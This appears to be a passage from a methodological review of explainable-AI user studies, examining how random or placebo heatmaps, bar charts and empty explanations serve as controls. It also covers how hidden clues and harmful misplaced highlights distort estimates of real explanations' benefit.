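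Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, split people's losses into two parts by comparing their performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the machine's. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall. Guo and colleagues measure it as the drop in the ideal decision-maker's score when it has to follow the machine exactly as often as the participants did. Discrimination loss comes from following the machine on the wrong cases, and is the remaining gap between that reduced score and the participants' actual score. The method requires the answer each person would have given unaided, but participants here gave only one answer per review, after seeing the label.

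In the hotel-review data, showing the heatmap and stating the classifier's 87% accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but stating the accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss, which fits the simpler figures above. Guo and colleagues also found that always following the classifier would have beaten the participants in every condition, and that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from having people's own answers. They conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and machines can do better together than either alone. It was also a nearly ideal setting for a placebo to look beneficial, because almost anything that made people defer to the classifier would have raised their scores.

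The same analysis gave a different result for an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from a machine about as accurate as they were. They followed it a little too often, but this had almost no effect on their performance. Nearly all of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations produced no significant improvement. A random heatmap that only made people agree with the machine more often would presumably have improved accuracy very little in that task.

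Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which nobody sees the machine's advice, using the hotel reviews as one of ten datasets. One person and the machine answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. On the hotel reviews, this procedure was about 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw the label alone. Its accuracy was practically indistinguishable from that of people who saw the label with random highlights, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.2 points worse to 2.9 points better.

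A short calculation shows why the two came out level. People working alone were barely better than chance on this task, so suppose their answers are decided by coin tosses. The first toss matches the machine's answer half the time, and when it doesn't, a second toss picks the machine's answer half the time. The final answer then matches the machine's in 75% of cases, and by the formula above its accuracy is 13 + 0.74 × 75 = 68.5%. The random-highlights group was close to both figures, agreeing with the machine 73.4% of the time and answering correctly 69.3% of the time.

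Berger and colleagues also found no clear overall improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong across all the conditions with explanations in their datasets. In the ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with a machine that was right adopted its answer only 34% of the time. If people usually rely too little on accurate machines, random highlights could raise accuracy considerably in other tasks too.

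In more recent experiments with other kinds of explanation, some groups were similarly poor at telling right advice from wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. With written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time. Experienced people were more selective, switching to right advice 51.1% of the time and to wrong advice 36.9% of the time. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched to wrong advice more often (59.0%) than to right advice (53.0%). Highlights were less persuasive than written explanations or bar charts when the AI was right, so the large effect in the hotel-review experiment may not carry over to every task and display.

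The closest recent parallel to the 63% share is in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which measured confidence instead of agreement. It used the electricity-forecast task described earlier, in which language models had stood in for human readers. It estimated that real written explanations raised confidence by 1.10 units and explanations borrowed from other cases raised it by 0.68, so the placebo reproduced 62% of the gain. The placebo's effect was borderline (p = 0.051), which makes the share very uncertain, so the match with the hotel reviews is probably a coincidence. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* found that people rated the explanatory power of real and placebo explanations about equally, even though the real ones led to higher puzzle scores. In that task, people had to work out the answer themselves and could not get it by agreeing with a machine.

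## When random or uninformative heatmaps leave performance unchanged or lower it

In the hotel-review study, people who saw random highlights were more accurate than people with no explanation but less accurate than those who saw real heatmaps. In some other experiments, all the groups did about equally well. In others, only the real heatmaps helped, or uninformative maps seemed to make people worse.

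### When all the groups do about equally well

For their 2020 age-guessing study, Chu and colleagues recruited 1,058 crowdworkers, about 83 per condition, who each made roughly ten guesses. The model's guesses had been more accurate than earlier human guesses for half the photographs.

The good maps came from the model whose guesses participants saw. The faulty maps came from the second model, trained on altered backgrounds, and the random maps marked an area near the edge of the photograph. The last column of the table shows how far people's guesses were from the model's, compared with the group that saw the model's guess alone. A negative number means people followed the model more closely than that group did.

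| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years (95% interval) | Change in distance from the model's guess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 (9.4 to 10.5) | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 (7.8 to 9.0) | – |
| + good map | 8.0 (7.5 to 8.5) | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| + faulty map | 8.5 (8.0 to 9.1) | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| + random map | 8.7 (8.1 to 9.2) | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) |

Seeing the model's guess reduced people's average error by 1.6 years. Adding a map of any kind did not significantly change their accuracy or how closely they followed the model. Random highlights had made people follow the hotel-review classifier more, but here the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, possibly because these random maps visibly missed the face.

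Many participants didn't seem to mind the random maps. They rated them 4.71 out of 7 on average for how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, compared with 5.37 for the good maps. One participant noticed that the model did badly at finding the face, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". People can judge for themselves whether a guessed age is plausible, so they may have had little need for the map.

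The study doesn't rule out a modest effect. Chu and colleagues calculated that they had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between two groups, but they based this on earlier guesses, which varied less than those they later collected. The published intervals imply a chance of about 70%. The content effect (good versus random maps) was 0.7 years, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 1.4. An effect of 0.7 years would be nearly half the benefit of seeing the model's guess.

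Results from two other groups make it harder to attribute that gap to the content of the maps. One group saw random maps but was not told the model's accuracy, unlike the groups in the table that had the model's help. Its average error was 8.0 years, the same as with good maps. The other group saw no maps, but its instructions introduced the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot. Its average error was also 8.0 years. Pat's name and picture contain no information about any prediction, so they are a kind of placebo too. When effects are this small, whether heatmaps appear to work can depend on which placebo they are compared with.

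A decision tree that combined people's guesses with the model's reduced the error from 8.4 to 7.1 years, so there was still room for improvement. The maps also seem to have contained useful information. Chu and colleagues looked through 200 of them and wrote a short guide advising people to look mainly around the eyes and at lines on the face. Among people who never saw the model's guess, the guide reduced the error by about 1.2 years, while individual maps produced no significant gain.

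When all the groups do equally well, the heatmaps may still contain useful information that people can't extract. The study had no oracle map, but it could detect a large effect, since seeing the model's guess clearly helped participants.

### Equal accuracy can hide different behaviour

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 people accept or reject a classifier's labels for photographs. About half the participants saw photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, and the rest saw only dogs, labelled by breed. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area of a picture that best supports the label.

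The control was an "object map" from a separate network that marks whatever object stands out in a photograph. The map didn't depend on the classifier, but it wasn't random, since it often covered the whole animal.

| Shown with label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dogs | Agreement when the label was right, dogs | Agreement when it was wrong, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
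| Object map | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |

The accuracy columns include photographs that Nguyen and colleagues had subtly altered to fool the classifier. The agreement columns leave these out.

The object map barely changed accuracy for people who saw dogs, because two effects nearly cancelled out. These people accepted correct labels about four percentage points less often, which lowered accuracy, and wrong labels about four and a half points less often, which raised it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people expected a map to show the detail that distinguishes two breeds, and rejected the label when the map highlighted the whole dog or something irrelevant. This is plausible, but they inferred it from examples they looked at afterwards, and differences of four points could be chance.

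One of the real heatmaps, Extremal Perturbation, caused the clearest harm. On dog images, people who saw it were about five points less accurate than people who saw the object map or no map, and both differences were significant. It often highlighted the dog's face, which may have made wrong labels look convincing. Comparing the real heatmap only with the object map would also have revealed a gap, but not whether the real heatmap lowered accuracy or the object map raised it.

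The extra agreement lowered accuracy especially sharply with this mix of pictures because only a third of the labels were right. At that rate, the earlier formula implies that each extra point of agreement lowers accuracy by a third of a point if discrimination stays the same. In the hotel-review study, each extra point raised accuracy by 0.74 of a point.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs in their usual proportions, where the classifier is mostly right. People who saw only the label and confidence would have been four points more accurate than an automatic rule that accepts confident labels. People who also saw a map would have been about six to eight points more accurate than the rule, even with the object map. The same uninformative map can therefore appear useless or helpful depending on the mix of cases.

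### When only the real heatmaps help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested heatmaps on three tasks in which people predicted a classifier's output. It recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of 723 after screening, with about 30 in each condition of each task. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training pictures and then seven test pictures. During training, they saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods, bottom-up saliency maps as an uninformative control, or no explanation.

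The paper's "Utility" score is in effect a group's average accuracy divided by the no-explanation group's, so a score of 1 means no benefit. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds, with Utility in brackets.

| Task | No explanation | Bottom-up map | Best real heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% (1) | 58.6% (0.95) | 82.5% (1.34), Grad-CAM |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% (1) | 76.7% (1.02) | 85.0% (1.13), SmoothGrad |
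| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% (1) | 56.1% (0.94) | 60.0% (1.00), plain gradients |

The leaf task comes closest to the result a heatmap designer would hope for. The control map made almost no difference, while the best real heatmap raised accuracy by nearly ten points. Choosing the best of six methods after seeing the results favors real heatmaps, but even the worst had a Utility of 1.05, and three were significantly better than no explanation. The obvious interpretation is that people benefited from what the heatmaps showed about the model.

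That interpretation has two weak points. Participants may have ignored the control maps, which would inflate the content effect. The control maps may also have raised and lowered performance by equal amounts. If each effect were three points, the control group would match the no-explanation group, but the estimated content effect would still be three points too large.

Comparing real and random heatmaps also can't show how accurate a heatmap must be to help. Baer and colleagues examined this in 2026 with the curve-classification experiment described earlier, in which 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the feature that determined the answer.

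| Change in correctness | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | Inconclusive |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 points (−14.2 to −1.9) | Accuracy fell |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 points (−7.0 to 3.2) | No fall of ten points or more |

Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which making the highlights worse has little effect. They can't say exactly where it is, and a steady decline from 100% to 70% would also fit the data.

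The averages hide a split between participants. With fully correct highlights, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. The standard deviation of scores in these two groups was about 13 percentage points, close to the 11 expected if everyone guessed, so most of these people were probably guessing. Worse highlights seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

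When real heatmaps do no better than random ones, the attribution method may be partly right but not accurate enough for people to learn from, in which case a more accurate method could still help. Researchers who know where the important features are can test this possibility by adding a condition with partly displaced highlights.

However, this experiment couldn't show whether the displaced highlights did harm. Without highlights, people would probably have been guessing too, so the displaced highlights couldn't have lowered their accuracy. To detect harm, researchers need a task that people can do reasonably well without help.

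### When uninformative maps lower performance

The earlier claim that uninformative maps harm people comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which concludes that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group, which saw uninformative maps, averaged below the no-explanation group in only two of the three tasks, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. With about 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, the standard error of the difference is nearly three points, even assuming independent answers. The deficits of 3.0 points for huskies and wolves and 3.8 points for foxes could therefore easily be due to chance.

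The fox result is especially weak. An overall test found no significant differences among the eight groups, and three of the real methods, including Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than the control. In the first round, people with control maps scored slightly higher than people with no explanation. Most of their overall deficit came from the last round, when they scored 48.5% and the no-explanation group scored 58.8%.

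With huskies and wolves, there is at least good reason to expect harm. The classifier relied on the background, whereas a bottom-up map will often mark the animal, drawing attention away from the background. Simply naming the animal would match the classifier's answer only half the time, because the classifier was wrong in half of the pictures. Participants had also practised working out a model's rule from heatmaps before the experiment, which gave them reason to take the maps seriously.

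Researchers could test this by inverting the control maps so that they mark the background. If the original maps lowered performance by drawing attention to the animal, the inverted maps should help people predict the classifier, even though they would still contain no information from it.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), mentioned earlier, provides much stronger evidence of harm. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants had five seconds to decide whether a tray of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each photograph, a message showed whether a simulated AI had found a fault. In one part of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. Some boxes were misplaced, surrounding an intact bar even though the AI was right that the tray contained a faulty one.

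| Position of the box | Errors without the box | Errors with the box |
|---|---|---|
| On the fault, experiment 1 | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Misplaced, experiment 1 | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| On the fault, experiment 2 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Misplaced, experiment 2 | 29.3% | 54.1% |

All four differences were significant. The benefit of correct boxes and the harm from misplaced ones were both larger in the second experiment, which used only the type of fault that had been hardest to see in the first. Boxes reduced errors overall in both experiments because far more of them were correct than misplaced.

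People could have avoided every error in the misplaced trials by accepting the AI's message. Instead, many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar and concluded that the whole tray was fine. Eye tracking in the second experiment supports this account. People searched the rest of the tray for 1.6 seconds when there was a misplaced box, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% of trials without a box.

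The same shortcut worked well when the AI reported a fault in an intact tray. In those trials, people with a box decided faster without making more errors. So checking the box was a reasonable strategy that failed only when the AI was right and the box was wrong. Misplaced boxes lowered agreement with correct advice from 70.7% to 45.9% in the second experiment, whereas random highlights in the hotel-review study raised it.

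*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) describes similar harm in medicine. Highlights from an accurate classifier improved people's performance, but those from poorer classifiers lowered it, mainly because people missed targets that had no highlight. Baer and colleagues also cite experiments on identifying birds, recognising architectural styles and solving logic puzzles where incorrect explanations made people perform worse.

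A random-heatmap control can underestimate the damage that occasional errors do in an otherwise reliable system. In the chocolate-inspection study by Müller and colleagues, 70% of the boxes marked a real fault, so the inspectors had good reason to rely on them. People who saw only random boxes would sometimes spot a fault outside the box and might learn to ignore the boxes, so each misplaced box might harm them less than it harmed the inspectors. Researchers who want to measure the damage from occasional errors should mix misplaced highlights with correct ones, as Müller and colleagues did.

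### How harm exaggerates the benefit of real heatmaps

When uninformative heatmaps lower performance, real heatmaps look better by comparison. The table shows how much this exaggerates their benefit in the experiments above, using the best real heatmap for the two animal tasks.

| Experiment | Advantage over uninformative or misplaced highlights | Advantage over no highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, experiment 2 | 52.2 points | 30.8 points |
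| Husky or wolf | 23.9 points | 20.9 points |
| Kit fox or red fox | 3.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Guessing ages | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |

Only the chocolate experiment demonstrated harm, so the other gaps may be due to chance. But a chance dip in the random-heatmap group exaggerates the benefit of real heatmaps just as real harm would. In the fox task, without a no-explanation group, the best heatmap would have appeared to give a four-point advantage, although people who saw no explanation did just as well.

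A designer deciding whether to add heatmaps to a product should look at how real heatmaps compare with no highlights, because the usual alternative is no heatmap.

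## When random explanations score above chance

On a task with two possible answers, researchers can compare the random group's score with the 50% expected from guessing. Random explanations contain no helpful information, so if people who see them score well above 50%, some other part of the task is helping them. A large 2020 experiment by Dinu and colleagues seems to have contained a clue that helped participants in this way.

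### Choosing the better of two price models

The 796 crowdworkers were each asked ten times to pick the better of two models that predict Airbnb prices, using bar charts of feature importance. The bars came from ridge regression, lasso, SHAP or random weights. Ridge and lasso are linear models that penalise large weights, and lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Participants also saw an error figure for each model.

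The control works the same way for bar charts as for heatmaps. Both show one attribution score per feature, bar charts as length and heatmaps as colour, and the experimenter can replace the scores without changing the format. A bar chart doesn't cover the input, so it can't draw people's attention to the wrong part of a picture. That makes this experiment less informative about distraction, but it doesn't affect the comparison with guessing.

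Dinu and colleagues adapted the task from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. In the original task, crowdworkers compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from accidental features such as authors' names. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious websites, while a cleaned-up version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone who chose by accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse classifier. Participants saw explanations of the classifiers' predictions for six posts, and most chose correctly.

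That study had no control group with random explanations or without explanations, and everyone judged the same pair of classifiers. With a single pair, any rule of thumb is either always right or always wrong, so a clue outside the explanations could alone have produced a very high score. The experimenters ruled out one such clue by randomising which side of the screen each classifier appeared on.

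### Sixty percent correct with random bars

With random bars, people chose correctly 49.5% of the time on one dataset and 60.2% on the other. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the lower displayed error. This rule gave the right answer for five of the ten pairs in the first dataset and six of the ten in the second, so always following it would have scored 50% and 60%.

Both predictions are within half a point, but only the second is evidence for the rule. Let *r* be the share of pairs on which the rule is right and *q* the share of choices that people make by following it. If they guess the rest,

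$$\text{accuracy} = 50\% + q\,(r - 50\%).$$

When *r* is 50%, accuracy is 50% whatever *q* is, so results on the first dataset can't show whether people followed the rule or guessed at random. When *r* is 60%, accuracy reaches 60% only if everyone follows the rule every time. If people followed it for half their choices and guessed on the rest, they would score 55%.

If the participants were split evenly among the four kinds of chart and the two datasets, each group had about 100 people and made about 1,000 choices. Even if those choices were independent, the 95% interval around 60.2% would run from about 57% to 63%. To reach 57%, people would have had to use the rule for roughly 70% of their choices, which is a lot given that the instructions warned them against it.

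Dinu and colleagues call their explanation speculation, and one informative figure can't establish much more. People could also have reached 60% by following the rule only when the two errors were far apart, if the rule happened to be right on those pairs, or by using a different clue that pointed to the same answers. No group did the task without bars, so the study can't show whether the extra ten points depended on having a chart.

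If people did use the rule, they were being sensible. Nothing in the random bars could help them identify the better model, while the error figures at least described the real models, so it is not surprising if a warning failed to stop people from using the figures. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) objects to studies that score people's decisions using information the participants never received, as happened to people shown random bars.

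A more direct test would split the pairs by whether the rule gives the right answer. Let *a* be people's accuracy on pairs where the better model has the lower error, and *b* their accuracy on the other pairs. If people follow the rule for a share *q* of their choices and guess the rest, then *a* − *b* equals *q*. For example, if they used the rule half the time, *a* would be 75% and *b* would be 25%. Dinu and colleagues published their anonymised data, so other researchers could run this test without recruiting new participants.

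### What the clue does to the other results

The table compares three of the groups on the second dataset with each baseline.

| Bars | Correct choices | Compared with guessing | Compared with random bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69.5% | +19.5 points | +9.3 points |
| Random | 60.2% | +10.2 points | – |
| Ridge | 46.7% | −3.3 points | −13.5 points |

More than half of the 19.5-point accuracy gain with SHAP also appeared with random bars. Without the random group, the natural conclusion would have been that SHAP caused the whole gain.

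Subtracting the random group's score is a slightly harsh correction, though, because it assumes that people with SHAP bars used the clue as much as people with random bars did. They can't have followed it every time, or they would have scored exactly 60%. If the rule was right for six of the ten pairs in the SHAP condition too, then

$$0.6a + 0.4b = 69.5\%.$$

On a set of pairs where the rule was right half the time, the same people would have scored the plain average of *a* and *b*. This average is lowest when *a* is 100%, which makes *b* 23.75% and the average 61.9%. So on balanced pairs, SHAP's advantage over guessing would still have been at least 11.9 points. The 9.3-point figure instead measures how much SHAP added to what people managed without useful bars.

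The ridge result changes even more: ridge bars look useless compared with guessing but harmful compared with random bars, since people did 13.5 points worse with real information about a model than with none. Guessing instead of following the lower-error rule would lower the score by only ten points, so the ridge bars may also have led people towards the wrong model. But the ridge score of 46.7% is only about two standard errors below 50%, even assuming independent choices.

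These gaps may also have arisen because the groups saw different model pairs. The difference in accuracy between the two models in a pair varied with the explanation method, so some groups may have had harder choices than others. The lower-error rule may also have worked better for some groups' pairs. With only ten pairs, a group's score changes by ten points if everyone gets one pair right instead of wrong, which is more than SHAP's lead over random bars. These figures fit Dinu and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations helped little and sometimes led to worse decisions, but the exact size of each gap shouldn't carry much weight.

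*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how much written explanations improve predictions of a language model's output, and also found a benefit from random ones. Pointing to the sentence with the highest attribution score raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 points, and pointing to a random sentence raised it by 4.5. For a second format, the gains were 8.9 and 4.0 points, so random evidence reproduced 45% of the benefit. The random explanations may have helped here because they happened to overlap with the important sentences.

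### Separating ability from difficulty

A group's average can be high because its members are good at the task or because its items are easy. To separate the two, Dinu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty. In the simplest models of this type, with a term added for the kind of explanation,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} + \text{explanation} - \text{difficulty})}}.$$

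When ability and difficulty are equal and the explanation adds nothing, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Someone who does well on items that most people get wrong gets a higher ability score than someone who does equally well on easy ones. The explanation term estimates how much a type of chart helps a person of a given ability on an item of a given difficulty.

Such a model doesn't remove a clue. Pairs will look easy when the lower error marks the better model and hard when it marks the worse one, but the difficulty scores don't show why. If every group judges the same pairs, their difficulty affects all the groups alike. If the pairs differ between methods, as they did in the size of the accuracy gap, one method's explanations can appear better because its pairs were easier.

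*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used a similar statistical model, but scored people's intuitive performance separately from their understanding of the AI model, with separate item difficulties for each. People who could ask for explanations interactively understood the AI model better than people who got a fixed set (p = 0.004), while the two groups' intuitive scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.27 on average over 100 runs). Without the comparison of intuitive scores, the gap in understanding could have reflected a difference in what the groups already knew.

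### How to find a clue before it spoils a study

Researchers can start by listing every rule a participant could apply without reading the explanation, then scoring each rule on the actual items. For the Airbnb task, the list might include choosing the model with the lower error, the model on the left, the one with more bars or the one with the longest single bar. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed the six-out-of-ten rule before anyone took part.

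Clues like this are the normal result of using few items. A rule that has nothing to do with the right answer will be correct on exactly five of ten items only 24.6% of the time. If five such rules are unrelated to each other, the chance that every one is correct on exactly five items is less than one in a thousand. With 40 items, deviations from 50% are typically half as many percentage points as with ten.

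A list only covers the rules that someone thought of. Researchers can look for others by training an algorithm on everything participants will see except the explanation, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* did in 2022. The table compares the algorithm's accuracy in two tasks with that of people who also had no explanation.

| Task | Algorithm, 16 examples | Algorithm, 1,000 examples | People |
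|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict whether raising one feature raises the output | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

In the first task, the case itself reveals much about the output, so random explanations should score well above 50%. This is not a flaw, but it makes 50% the wrong baseline. In the second task, the algorithm found only a weak pattern after 1,000 examples, and people found none.

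The algorithm needs far more examples than a typical study has items. *Explanations are a Means to an End* warns that when a display is complicated, the best possible score calculated from a limited sample can look perfect because the calculation has fitted noise. It recommends grouping similar displays and checking the result on cases left out of the calculation. Researchers with ten items should therefore train the algorithm on the larger pool those items came from, and use the list of simple rules for the ten themselves.

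A clean result from either check does not prove that the items contain no clues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) studied a common test for clues, in which a model sees only part of each item. They built datasets with trivial patterns that no such model could detect, because the patterns appear only when the parts are combined. They also examined a well-known collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. Some pairs had counted as hard because a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. Adding trivial patterns from the first sentence let the model solve 15% of these pairs.

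The next step is therefore a pilot without explanations. With thirty people answering ten items each, it would measure accuracy to within about six percentage points, assuming independent answers. That is precise enough to notice a clue that raises accuracy by ten points. The participants should be new to the task. In *CoAX* (2026), people answered every case first without the explanation and then with it, thinking aloud so that researchers could identify their strategies. In its two-session design, the no-explanation version never came second, because people would have carried over what they had learned from the explanations.

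Participants' descriptions of their strategy need to be checked against their answers. In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, only 12 of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps named the right pattern afterwards. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Comparing each person's choices with every rule on the list may reveal a clue that the person used but could not describe.

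Once researchers know the clue, they can try to rebalance the items so that it gives the correct answer half the time. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, asked people to predict a classifier's output from texts with highlighted words, using random highlights as a baseline. The obvious clue was each text's true topic, which matched the classifier's answer for 93.9% of the newsgroup posts. Nguyen therefore sampled up to 50 texts from each of four categories, two in which the classifier was right and two in which it was wrong.

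But the classifier had made only about 44 mistakes on the 717 test posts. The sample seems to have contained all of them, plus 100 posts the classifier got right, which matches the 144 posts implied by the number of judgments. A person who ignored the highlights and always recognised the true topic would still have scored 69%. Random highlights could therefore have looked quite effective compared with 50%. To balance the set fully, Nguyen would have had to leave out more than half of those 100 correctly classified posts.

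Balancing also makes a study less realistic. Lower error is usually a reason to prefer a model, so a study that makes it useless as a clue is weaker evidence of how people choose models at work. Researchers who care about that setting can keep that clue and use the no-explanation group's score as the baseline.

Researchers have to rerun the random condition after any change to the items. If the no-explanation group now scores 50% and the random group still scores higher, the random explanations probably contain the clue, for instance in the number of bars on each chart.

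## Telling belief, attention and effort apart

In the hotel-review study, random highlights made people agree with the classifier far more often, so the effect didn't depend on what the highlights showed. This result doesn't establish why people agreed more. As suggested earlier, they may have believed that the machine had reasons for its answer, shifted their attention to the marked words, or worked more carefully. They may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to use the highlights.

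These causes have different consequences for a product. If random highlights work by making people believe the machine, a sentence of text might work just as well, and either will do harm when the machine is wrong. If the highlights make people more careful, they could help even when the machine gives no answer. An effect that comes from participants wanting to please the experimenter will probably disappear outside the study.

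### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Agreement with the machine | Does the position of the marks matter? | Time per case | Accuracy when the prediction is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the machine has reasons | Rises whether the machine is right or wrong | Only if the marks look absurd | Same or shorter | No change |
| Attention drawn to the marks | Depends on what the marks cover | Yes | Shorter or longer | Higher if the marks cover useful parts, lower if they don't |
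| More careful work | Rises when the machine is right, falls when it is wrong | No | Longer | Higher |
| Wish to please the experimenter | Rises if people think that is the aim | No | Shorter or longer | No change, unless people try harder |

No single measurement separates belief, attention, effort and a wish to please. In the hotel-review study, participants' agreement rose for both right and wrong labels, which is consistent with belief, but a wish to please would have had the same effect.

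A highlight's position is also an imperfect test of attention, because it may affect how much people trust the model. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* cites work by Nourani and colleagues (2019) in which explanations that went against people's expectations lowered their estimate of the model's accuracy. A highlight on an empty patch of sky may therefore reduce agreement by making the model look unreliable, even if it distracts nobody. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing highlights that look equally sensible but differ in usefulness, or by hiding the prediction, so that people have no advice to distrust.

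### Belief and the photocopier study

The idea that an empty explanation can work as well as a real one goes back to a field experiment at a library photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask 120 people who were about to make copies if the experimenter could go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

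| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% | 37.5% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% | 50.0% |
| Real | 94% | 42% | 62.5% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a request that comes with any reason, and that they consider the reason only when the favour would inconvenience them. If people treat machines similarly, random highlights should raise agreement most in quick, low-stakes decisions.

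The evidence for this is thin. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given no reason. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated a standard error of 14 percentage points for this 33-point difference. Over both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that an empty reason works for small favours but not large ones depends on the difference between the two effects, which is 33 points with a standard error of 19.

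*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984) reports four studies, including an attempt at a partial replication. In one, 82 people at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Folkes concluded that people do think about the reasons they hear. The wording differed from the original, so this doesn't settle whether the original effect exists. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one most later writers took from the original study.

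The photocopier study is also a loose analogy for heatmap studies. Participants were deciding whether to do a stranger a favour, a choice with no correct answer, and those who agreed after a poor excuse may simply have been polite.

### Empty explanations from a machine

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier design to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background, split into three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones about calories and nutritional values, and the third saw empty ones. For example, the app asked the third group for personal details "because they are necessary for the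 algorithm".

The median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, a difference of four against none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 on an exact test).

One of the empty explanations also included a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to this promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation. Random highlights avoid this problem because they contain no claim in words, although the text that introduces them can contain one.

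Eiband and colleagues recommend placebo explanations as a baseline, and so do Ooge, Kato and Verbert, who found that explanations raised adolescents' initial trust in an e-learning system.

### Changing what people believe about the highlights

To isolate the effect of belief, experimenters can show everyone the same random highlights and vary only the description. One group reads that the highlights mark words the computer relied on, another that a previous participant chose them, and a third that a program picked them at random. Any difference in agreement must then come from what people believe about the highlights.

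Existing studies that varied whether an explanation seemed to come from a human or a machine used other kinds of explanation, and their results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. It also cites Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that empty explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. By contrast, Pias and colleagues (2024) found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier compared with no explanation. The first two studies measured impressions and the third measured agreement, which may explain the difference.

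Researchers can also combine the description with real and random highlights. Drug researchers call this a balanced placebo design:

| | Described as the machine's reasons | Described as random |
|---|---|---|
| Real highlights | Content and belief | Content without belief |
| Random highlights | Belief without content | Neither |

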